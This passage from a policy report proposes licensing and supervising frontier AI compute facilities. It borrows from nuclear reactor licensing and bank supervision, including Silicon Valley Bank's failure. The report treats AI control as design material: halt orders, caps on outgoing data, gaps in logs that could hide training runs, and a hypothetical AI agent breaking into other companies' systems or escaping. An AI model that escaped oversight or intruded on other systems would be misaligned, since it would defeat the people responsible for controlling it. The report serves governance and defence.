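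A takeover punishes the owner less if the government compensates it. A company that only rents out computing power might lose little, but a developer that used the site for its own models would lose control over what it trained. Running the 500 MW site for 90 days could cost the government about $1 billion, based on the earlier hardware estimate, though customers' fees would cover some of that.

Finding an administrator would be difficult too. A rival cloud company would have the skills but also a motive to study the operator's technology and take its customers, while a government agency would probably have too few engineers. The authority could approve several independent managers in advance and require every operator to keep a sealed set of passwords, supplier contracts and operating instructions for them. Most of the technicians would have to stay on, so the administrator would need the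 power to pay them and dismiss anyone who still took orders from the old owners.

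## Nuclear reactor licensing as a model

Nearly every license condition described so far has a counterpart at a nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a plant's design, limits how it runs, reviews major changes and stations inspectors on site. Since May 2025 the NRC has been rewriting most of its rules on President Trump's orders, so anyone using it as a model would have to choose between the old rules and the new ones.

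### Vogtle Unit 3, from application to operation

Older American reactors needed two approvals, a construction permit before the plant was built and an operating license afterward. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, this raised concerns that a company could invest heavily in a plant and then fail to get the license to run it. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a combined license, which covers both building and operating and lists the tests that the finished plant must pass.

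Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to start up under a combined license. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, applied for the license in March 2008. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the central document in any application is the safety analysis report. It describes the design, the site, hypothetical accidents, and the safety features that would prevent each accident or limit the damage. NRC staff check the report, an independent committee of experts also reviews it, and the NRC must hold a hearing before it decides.

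Southern Nuclear got its license for Vogtle Unit 3 in February 2012, just under 48 months after applying. It then had to complete 398 inspections, tests and analyses, according to Power Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. It finished these in July 2022, and the NRC let it load fuel a few days later. Meanwhile, the estimated cost of Vogtle's two new reactors had risen from $14 billion to over $30 billion, as Enerdata reported. Unit 3's license runs until August 2062.

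Applicants and operators pay for nearly all of this, because the law requires the NRC to recover through fees about 100% of its budget, apart from some excluded activities. In recent years it has charged a little over $300 an hour for reviews and a little over $5 million a year for each operating reactor.

A compute operator's safety analysis could cover events such as an employee copying model weights, an attacker taking over the scheduling software, or an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. For each event, the operator would calculate how soon staff would notice, how quickly they could stop it, and how much data could leave in the meantime.

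The review would have to be much faster than Vogtle's. Earlier cost estimates assume the chips have a working life of four years, so a four-year review would last as long as the chips, and even an 18-month review would take up more than a third of that time. The authority should therefore check the chips separately when the operator is ready to install them, without reopening its approval of the building.

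### Technical specifications

A reactor license includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant runs. The table gives a typical reactor example of each kind of specification and a possible equivalent for a compute facility.

| Kind of limit | Reactor | Compute facility |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Maximum pressure of the cooling water | At most 11 gigabytes a day may leave the weight storage |
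| Automatic setting | Pressure at which the reactor shuts itself down | Hardware closes the outgoing link above 1 megabit per second |
| Condition for operation | Enough working backup generators | Two working ways to cut the power, and a shutdown manager on duty |
| Required test | Start each backup generator every month | Stop a test job every month and power down the site every year |
| Design feature | Spacing of stored fuel | Separate network for shutdown commands |
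| Administrative rule | Minimum staff on each shift | Two people present when anyone handles model weights |

A reactor's conditions for operation come with deadlines. If one of two backup generators fails, for example, the operator often has 72 hours to repair it before having to start shutting down the reactor. Similarly, if one of a compute facility's two ways to cut the power failed, its license could give the operator 72 hours to repair it. An operator that missed the deadline would have to stop every job above the reporting threshold within an hour. If both ways failed, the operator would have to stop those jobs immediately. Setting these rules in advance would avoid arguments during an emergency about how serious the fault was.

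The license also caps the reactor's power, at 3,400 megawatts of heat for Vogtle 3, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*. An operator that wants to raise the cap must apply for a "power uprate". The NRC calculates that approved uprates have added about six gigawatts of electricity to the grid, roughly the output of six large reactors. A cap on capacity can therefore leave plenty of room for growth.

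### Changes that need approval

An operator replaces thousands of parts over a plant's life, and the NRC could not review each one. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can make a change without NRC approval unless it alters the technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure. The others cover new types of accident, failures with new results, weaker limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from approved methods of calculation. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change and sends the NRC summaries at least every two years.

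The operator of a reactor with a pre-approved standard design, such as Vogtle 3, also needs NRC approval to change the most protected design details, known as Tier 1. The NRC now says that some of Vogtle's requests to change these details "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A compute license should therefore keep its list of protected details short.

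The "minimal increase" test suits reactors because engineers can estimate how often a core might be damaged, but nobody can make a comparable estimate of how often an AI system might escape. A compute license would therefore need criteria that an operator can check, such as whether a change lengthens any shutdown step, opens a new route for outgoing data, or leaves part of the cluster out of the logs.

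| Hardware change | Prior approval? |
|---|---|
| Replace a failed chip with the same model | No, but record it |
| Install a new chip model within the licensed computing limit | No, if shutdown and logging still pass their tests |
| Exceed the licensed computing limit | Yes |
| Link the cluster to another site | Yes |
| Replace the device that caps outgoing data | Yes, unless the new one is identical |
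| Replace a cooling pump | No |
| Send shutdown commands through different equipment | Yes |

### A site that doubles its capacity

Suppose the 50 MW site with 36,000 chips gets a 12-year license. The operator replaces each chip after four years, and each new generation does twice as much computing per megawatt. In year 6, it opens a second 50 MW hall.

| Year | Change | Power | FLOP per second | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization |
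|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Site opens | 50 MW | 3.6 × 10^19 | 80 days |
| 4 | New chips in first hall | 50 MW | 7.2 × 10^19 | 40 days |
| 6 | Second hall opens | 100 MW | 1.4 × 10^20 | 20 days |
| 8 | New chips in first hall | 100 MW | 2.2 × 10^20 | 13 days |
| 10 | New chips in second hall | 100 MW | 2.9 × 10^20 | 10 days |

A license that limited only power would require approval for the second hall in year 6 but not for the new chips in year 4, although each doubles the site's computing. A license that limited computing to the level at opening would require approval four times.

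A safety analysis with some headroom would be better. If the original analysis assumed 10^20 FLOP per second, the operator could replace its chips in year 4 after testing them and writing an evaluation. It would still need approval for the second hall, and could request a new limit of 3 × 10^20 at that point, enough to cover the later replacements too. The NRC already uses a similar method for environmental reviews. Under a rule that took effect in May 2026, applicants can rely on general findings for up to 100 of 119 environmental issues if their plant and site stay within stated assumptions, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

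In year 6 the authority would check whether the larger site could still carry out a halt order in time and whether its security was adequate for the more capable models it could train. The operator would then have to pass a shutdown test at 100 MW. If the review took six months, the operator could complete it while building the hall. If the review instead left 36,000 new chips idle for 18 months, the delay would cost about $600 million, based on the earlier estimate of hardware cost.

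### Resident inspectors and colored findings

At least two NRC inspectors work full time at each operating nuclear plant. The NRC grades significant findings by color, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red (high). It also assigns colors to statistics such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to choose a response based on the colors, from normal inspections to an order to shut down. Weaver recalls in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the NRC replaced an earlier system with this one in 2000 because people considered the old grades inconsistent and too subjective.

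For a compute facility, a shutdown test that finished a minute late might be rated green, and one in which both ways of cutting the power failed would be rated red. At the earlier estimate of $300,000 each, two resident inspectors would cost about $600,000 a year, a trivial amount for a $16 billion site. They would also see the small hardware changes the operator makes without approval.

In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, together with others, reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Weaver puts the previous level at about 2,000 hours per site a year, so a 38% cut would leave roughly 1,240. Spending on security inspections falls by half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC will inspect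 cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. After the current cycle, it will stop bringing its own mock attackers and will instead watch an exercise that the plant's operator runs.

A compute authority should not copy these security changes, because an operator could replace most of a cluster's chips in three years, and one that plans its own exercise can avoid testing its weak points. Another recent change is worth copying because it gives operators less reason to hide problems. White findings that an operator discovers itself no longer count against it in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still check the repair.

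### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order of May 23, 2025, required the NRC to decide on reactor licenses within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The deadline for the final rules passed in November 2026 with the largest rule still unfinished.

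| Subject | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | Alternative rules based on performance, for any type of reactor | Final in March 2026 |
| Test data | Applicants may reuse data from Energy Department and military reactors | Final in October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Limits of 6, 12 or 18 months | Applies from December 3, 2026 |
| Expert safety committee | No more required reviews of license renewals | Due in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
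| Plant changes | Operators may use risk calculations to show that a change needs no approval | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Renewals | Up to 40 years instead of 20 | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Reporting | Fewer routine reports and records | Proposed in September 2026 |

The NRC says its July proposal could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The September proposal would also change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

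Contested hearings often took years under the old rules. They will now start soon after a judge accepts an objection, instead of waiting for the staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Some power uprates could qualify for the six-month limit, which is a reasonable model for licensing the addition of a hall to a compute facility.

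Long intervals between renewals suit compute facilities much less than they suit reactors. The NRC argues that Congress limited reactor licenses to 40 years for antitrust and financial reasons, not safety, and that operators detect aging equipment early enough. But 40 years spans ten generations of chips. A license of about 12 years would let the authority reconsider the whole site at least once every three generations.

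The authority would also need to tighten conditions during a license's term. The NRC can change a certified reactor design only if the design broke the rules in force when the NRC approved it or if public safety requires a change. This limit protects investors, but a cluster's security requirements need regular updates. A compute license could fix the requirements for walls and shielding for its full term and let the authority update the requirements for software, access and outgoing data.

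### Did the old system buy safety or delay?

The industry's main complaint is delay. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, said at the signing of the 2025 order that companies were wasting time on "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that the American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two nuclear plants approved under the previous framework since 1989.

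That count makes licensing look like a bigger obstacle than it was. By 2022 the NRC had issued at least eight combined licenses, according to Power Magazine, but only Vogtle's led to finished reactors. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped projects that already had licenses. At Vogtle, the NRC took about four years to grant the license, and Southern Nuclear then took more than ten years to get Unit 3 ready for fuel. Regulation may have caused some of the later delay, since builders had to seek approval for minor design changes.

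Recent reviews have been much faster. The NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in December 2025, about eight months ahead of its original schedule, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The review also cost 11% less than planned, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The Tennessee Valley Authority got a construction permit for its Clinch River reactor after a 14-month review. The Kemmerer review ended before any of the changes in the table took effect, so better management can save time without new rules. But both reviews were for construction permits. The companies still need operating licenses, and it will be years before anyone can judge how well the faster reviews worked.

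Evidence on safety is also hard to interpret. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial reactor since Three Mile Island in 1979. Weaver says unplanned shutdowns, serious findings and events that could have led to accidents have become less common since 2000, and he concludes that the NRC can safely inspect less. But inspection hours barely changed over those years, so the inspections may have caused some of the improvement. He also credits equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The NRC plans to review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and could reverse the changes if safety declined.

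Critics worry that the NRC is losing the staff who would notice a decline. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House wants to cut almost 200 more full-time jobs. Opponents of the October rule on test data, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared it would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that it would still review each application itself.

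Even some supporters of nuclear power want limits on the reforms. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* backs many of the proposals but calls for "guardrails" and much more transparency, including publishing commissioners' votes. Morgan Lewis notes that NRC staff can now make most further changes to reactor oversight without a commission vote, and that the notices announcing these changes are not always public.

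The NRC's older licensing system probably improved safety somewhat, but it also took up time with details that hardly mattered. A compute authority could copy the binding limits and the rule on changes, but not the long hearings. It should expect political pressure, because a president who wants more computing could demand the same cuts the NRC is making now.

### Where the comparison holds

In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw 92 commercial reactors at 54 plants. Frontier compute facilities are also few and large, and governments can control the supply of chips much as they control enriched uranium. An accident at either kind of site could harm people who had no say in running it, although experts disagree much more about the danger from AI.

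The comparison with reactors is weaker for measuring danger. Reactor hazards are well understood, but a compute facility's safety analysis could not include an estimate of how likely a new model was to behave dangerously, even if it had good figures for shutdown times and data leaks. A facility that met all its technical specifications could therefore still train a dangerous model.

A reactor accident does most of its harm nearby, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers sites with few neighbors and requires emergency plans for the surrounding area. Neither precaution would help against a stolen model, which a thief could run on another continent. Limits on outgoing data therefore matter more for a compute facility than its location does.

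### When the same capability needs less computing

The physics of uranium doesn't change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, it would halve six times:

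10^26 FLOP ÷ 2^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilization, 1,000 current chips could do that much computing in about 45 days. They would draw 1.4 MW, less than half the lower threshold in Singapore's law. Within four years, then, an unlicensed server room could produce a capability that once needed a large licensed site.

In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited falling training costs as an argument against licensing AI models. They doubted that a government could enforce licenses as more people became able to build the models, and they expected licensing to concentrate the industry. The licensing authority could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have to supervise many ordinary businesses.

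In a paper later that year, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. Those companies will probably still discover new dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. This is the best argument for licensing large facilities despite the trend. The license would cover the places where new capabilities are likely to appear, and the authority could use what it learned there to warn hospitals, banks and software companies before smaller developers caught up. Licensing would not stop those developers, so the argument depends on people using the extra time well.

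### What licensing would cost a new operator

NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million and two million working hours preparing the information for its first design certification application. That amount would be almost a third of the $1.6 billion cost of the 36,000-chip site, but about 3% of the cost of a 500 MW site. A company with ten 500 MW sites could reuse much of the work.

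Start-ups can get through reactor licensing. TerraPower has a permit for Kemmerer, and the NRC issued one for X-energy's reactor design at a Texas site on an 18-month schedule, according to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*. But both companies have very rich backers, and younger firms such as Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the October rule on test data. Congress has also tried to help by cutting hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants.

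A compute authority could lower the cost further by publishing an approved design for a secure data hall that any operator could use. The design would cover walls, shielding, access and shutdown equipment. New operators who used it would have to prove only that they had built the hall correctly, that their chips worked with its controls and that their staff could run it. A certified reactor design similarly lets later applicants skip questions that the NRC has already settled.

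## Bank chartering and supervision as a model

A bank's license, called a charter, mostly describes the business and the people who will run it, whereas a reactor license mostly describes the plant. Regulators keep judging the business and its managers for as long as the bank is open. This approach might suit a compute authority, which can't calculate how likely a new model is to be dangerous but may be able to tell whether an operator is careless.

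### Getting a charter

A US bank can get its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. Applicants to the OCC submit a business plan with at least three years of financial projections, name their directors and senior managers, and show where their capital will come from. The OCC checks the managers' backgrounds and judges whether the bank could make a profit without taking unsafe risks. Most new banks also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which does its own review.

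A successful applicant first gets conditional approval, which doesn't yet allow it to open. It normally has 12 months to raise its capital and 18 months to open. Meanwhile it hires staff and sets up its systems, and examiners visit before the OCC gives final approval. For the first three years, a new bank usually needs the OCC's agreement before departing significantly from its business plan.

Conditional approval would let a compute operator borrow money and start building, but it would get its final license only after passing security and shutdown tests. The rule about business plans would be even more useful, because an operator licensed to rent chips to drug companies would have to ask the regulator before hosting a frontier AI developer, even if the developer passed every customer check.

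### How supervision works

Federal law requires a full examination of most banks at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for healthy banks with less than $3 billion in assets. Regulators supervise the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. These teams spend most of their time reading the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also question managers and carry out "horizontal" examinations, which compare how several banks handle the same risk. The OCC tends to keep examiners in the largest banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to.

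Examiners grade each bank on six components, known as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay what it owes on time) and sensitivity to market risks such as interest rates. Grades run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), according to the Federal Reserve. The bank also gets an overall grade, which isn't a simple average of the six.

If examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a private letter listing "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. The Federal Reserve (2022) sent Silicon Valley Bank one such letter, which gave managers 45 days to reply in writing. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the regulator can negotiate a private agreement before turning to formal sanctions. The bank may not publish its grades or the letters, which legally belong to the regulator.

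Examiners can object before a bank breaks any rule, which is the main difference from ordinary enforcement. They ask how managers reached a decision, whether the board understands the risks, and what would happen if the managers' assumptions were wrong. A profitable bank that obeys the law can still get a poor rating if it has outgrown its risk department.

### Rating an invented operator

Suppose a compute authority rates the company that runs the 500 MW site with 357,000 chips on the same five-point scale. The six components would be different, but the examiners would work in much the same way.

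| Component | What the examiners found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A test team failed to copy a dummy model in three weeks, but staff installed two software fixes late | 2 |
| Customer checks | 38 of 40 large customers' files name the real owners | 2 |
| Record quality | Job logs explain 97% of last month's chip-hours | 3 |
| Shutdown readiness | The last three annual shutdowns took 18, 22 and 27 minutes, against a limit of 30 | 3 |
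| Management | The board halved the night shift and never asked to see the shutdown times | 4 |
| Finances | Cash for 18 months, but one customer provides 60% of revenue | 2 |

The operator has passed every shutdown test, so an authority that only enforced rules would find no violation. An examiner would notice that the operator will probably fail the next test if the trend continues, and that the board has made failure more likely by cutting staff.

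The records cover 97% of chip-hours, but at a site this large the missing 3% is about 7.7 million chip-hours a month. If the gap stayed that large, an operator could hide a 10^26 FLOP training run in it over nine months.

The overall grade should be at most one step better than the worst component, so this operator's 4 for management gives it a 3 overall. The average of its six grades, 2.7, would be a poor basis for the overall grade, because an operator with a 5 for shutdown readiness and a 1 for everything else would average 1.7 even though it couldn't obey a halt order.

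| Overall grade | Full examination | What the grade triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | Nothing further |
| 2 | Every year | The operator fixes each finding by its deadline |
| 3 | Every six months | The board signs a repair plan within 45 days, and the site can't expand |
| 4 | Every three months | No new customers above the reporting threshold, and each large training run needs approval |
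| 5 | Examiners on site every day | Large training runs stop until the grade improves |

Unannounced inspections would continue at every grade. Before adding any chips, the hypothetical operator would have to restore the night shift or show that it could manage without one.

### Silicon Valley Bank as a test

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review counts 31 supervisory findings still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Twelve required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

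| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2021 | Examiners grade the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| November 2, 2021 | A new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| May 31, 2022 | Three urgent findings criticize the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | The overall grade falls to 3, but liquidity gets a 2 |
| November 15, 2022 | A finding calls the bank's interest rate forecasts unreliable |
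| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw over $40 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | California closes the bank |

The new team had considered a downgrade in autumn 2021 but held back because the previous team had just rated the bank satisfactory and officials wanted more evidence. In August 2022 the Federal Reserve told the bank to expect a private agreement, known as a memorandum of understanding, shortly. Officials spent more than seven months developing it, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

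Examiners were even slower to act on interest rates. The bank had broken its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but gave only advice until November 2022. They considered an in-depth examination in 2022, then postponed it to the third quarter of 2023.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, Silicon Valley Bank's managers responded to bad results from their models by changing the assumptions. In April 2022 they assumed that customers would leave deposits in the bank for longer, which made the interest rate risk look smaller without reducing it. In October they changed the assumptions in a stress test, which lowered the amount of cash it required by about $13 billion. A compute operator could similarly make a weak cap on outgoing data look adequate by assuming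 that a thief wouldn't compress a stolen model. The authority should set such assumptions itself.

### Why supervision failed

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his letter introducing the review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure (Federal Reserve (2023)) and said supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. According to the review, looser rules for mid-sized banks after a 2018 law also contributed, as did pressure on examiners to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. The threshold for the strictest supervision had risen from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision at SVB by at least three years. The supervisory team then grew suddenly from about eight people to a planned 20 and needed months to learn about the bank.

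In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), critics of the Federal Reserve argue that its examiners spent too much time on procedures and immaterial risks and failed to enforce existing liquidity rules. The examiners' open findings partly support this. Thirteen concerned information technology and data, six liquidity, and only one interest rates. In November 2022, examiners reported that they had checked 233 loans, although bad loans did not cause the bank to fail.

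The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases than on the 2018 law. Those factors explain the timing of SVB's failure better than its cause, since most banks survived the same increases. The speed of the run also mattered. SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion in deposits on March 10, 2023, whereas Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

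The complaints about procedures and about weak supervision are compatible, because examiners found plenty of problems but didn't rank them well or force the bank to fix the important ones. Barr said the Federal Reserve needed a culture that "empowers supervisors to act in the face of uncertainty", according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

A compute license could rely less on culture by requiring that a component's grade fall one step if the operator missed two deadlines for fixing the same finding, unless the head of the authority gave written reasons not to lower it. The authority should also assign a larger team when an operator starts building a bigger site, rather than after the site crosses a threshold.

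### Changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since moved toward narrower supervision. In December 2025 the FDIC told its examiners to focus on "material financial risks" before it had finished defining that term, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* (2026). The OCC and FDIC issued the final rule on August 27, 2026, and it took effect on November 2.

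Under the OCC and FDIC rule, an "unsafe or unsound practice" must depart from prudent banking and have caused, or be likely to cause, material financial harm (Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026)). A matter requiring attention must now involve a similar risk of harm or a violation of banking law (Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026)). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026)).

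In May 2026 the regulators also proposed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision would stop giving the management grade special weight in the overall grade, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) reports one criticism, that material financial harm is a lagging indicator, so examiners would see trouble too late.

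The Federal Reserve had already changed its separate ratings for the parent companies of large banks in November 2025, so that a company can now count as "well managed" with one grade of "Deficient-1" among its three. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had exactly one such grade, for governance, in August 2022.

The new approach might have directed SVB's examiners to interest rates sooner, but it might also have made them wait even longer for proof of material harm. Either way, a compute authority shouldn't copy it, because the harm it would guard against isn't financial. Poor login controls and an incomplete equipment inventory were side issues in SVB's collapse, but at a compute facility they could let someone steal a model or hide a cluster.

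### The case for supervising AI companies

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* is the fullest argument for such supervision, which it defines as broad power to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Under his proposal, the law would prohibit training above a computing threshold unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices between companies, but if they found serious risks, they could delay a release or revoke a license.

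Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be outdated, while supervisors can adjust as they learn. Supervisors could also find out about models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly argues that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. A compute facility meets the first condition only in part, because the authority can write ordinary rules for shutdown times and record keeping and needs an examiner's judgment mainly for security and management.

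A license for facilities would also cover less than Wills wants. An operator that only rents out chips can show examiners its security and customer files, but it normally can't see how customers test their models. Supervising those developers would require a separate law or a license condition that the operator passes on in its customer contracts.

### No ratios and few failures to learn from

US governments have overseen banks since around the start of the 19th century, according to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. Bank examiners have ratios for capital and liquidity, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. The essay on continuous supervision accepts this but argues that it strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because good rules would also need such measures.

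That reply is only partly convincing. Without agreed measures, operators will struggle to challenge unfair grades, and timid examiners will struggle to defend poor ones. SVB's examiners hesitated even though they had plenty of data. But ratios can also mislead. One standard ratio made SVB's deposits look stable because it didn't account for how many belonged to large, uninsured customers.

A facility is easier to measure than a model. Examiners can time a shutdown, count unexplained chip-hours and see how far a test attack gets. They can't yet learn from a long history of failures, so operators should have to report near misses, and the authority should examine the same weakness at several sites at once. The authority's grades will probably be unreliable in the first few years, so it should base severe consequences on measured results and use examiners' judgment mainly to decide where to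 look next.

### Captured examiners

Examiners who work closely with one company may come to share its views or hope for a job there, since companies can pay much more than the government. Supervisors' discretion makes favoritism hard to see. Regulatory capture is already a concern in AI policy, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influence could lead to it.

Wills lists remedies, including moving examiners to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they had supervised, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. New examiners need time to learn about a company, but at SVB the benefit of rotation outweighed this drawback. The first team had given the bank's liquidity the top grade for years, and the second found basic weaknesses in its first major examination.

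The first team was small and followed guidelines that called for light reviews of areas with good grades, so that contrast doesn't prove capture. For compute facilities, the authority could have an outside team re-examine one component at each site every year, starting with components that have long had good grades.

### Secrecy

SVB's depositors could not know that regulators had downgraded the bank in August 2022. The Federal Reserve published the grades only after the failure, and its *Preface* (2023) treats the release of such confidential information as exceptional. This secrecy also makes it hard for voters and Congress to tell whether the examiners are doing their job.

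Bank regulators have good reasons to keep examination results confidential. Companies share more when they trust examiners to keep the information private, and publishing a bank's bad rating could start a run. A compute facility has no depositors, but publishing a finding about a weak lock or an old software flaw would help an attacker.

The authority could publish some information without describing the weaknesses. One suggestion in the CAMELS consultation was to release banks' overall grades after 90 or 180 days. The authority could do the same for compute facilities and also publish the number and age of each operator's open findings every quarter. A similar list for banks would have shown that SVB had about three times as many findings as its peers, though publishing it might also have started the run on the bank earlier.

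Someone outside the authority should also see the full files. The Federal Reserve's inspector general separately reviewed the Fed's supervision of SVB in the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). A compute law could require a similar review after any theft of model weights or failed halt order, and let cleared members of Congress read current findings at any time.

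## Which agency could administer the license

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners acted too slowly, but nobody doubted their power over the bank. No US agency has that kind of power over frontier compute facilities. Whoever got the job would need:

- legal authority to require a license, attach conditions and order a halt
- technical staff who understand AI clusters and how people attack them
- cleared facilities, where staff can store and discuss classified information
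- experience of inspecting industrial sites
- independence from the operators and the White House
- speed, both in setting up the system and in an emergency
- freedom from any duty to promote the industry

The last test, drawn from nuclear power, is whether the agency would also promote the industry it licenses. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974, after critics argued that the two jobs conflicted. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and promotion ended up with the Energy Department.

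The table rates nine candidates as of December 2026, based on rough judgment. The row for a new body rates it on its first day, assuming Congress has given it full powers.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Technical staff | Cleared facilities | Inspection experience | Independence | Speed | No duty to promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's export bureau | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
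| Commerce's AI standards center | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| NRC | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Homeland Security's cyber agency | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Energy regulator (FERC) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| National Security Agency | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
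| New body | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| State governments | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

No existing federal agency has the legal authority to administer the license, but Congress could grant it with a single law. Skilled inspectors and secure buildings take years to acquire, so they matter more in choosing between agencies.

### Why Congress would probably have to act

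The export control statute covers technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear material and plants, and the Federal Power Act mainly covers interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. None of them requires permission to run computers in the United States.

An agency that stretched one of these laws to cover compute facilities would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. A rule about who may open a $16 billion data center would look similar. Courts also no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

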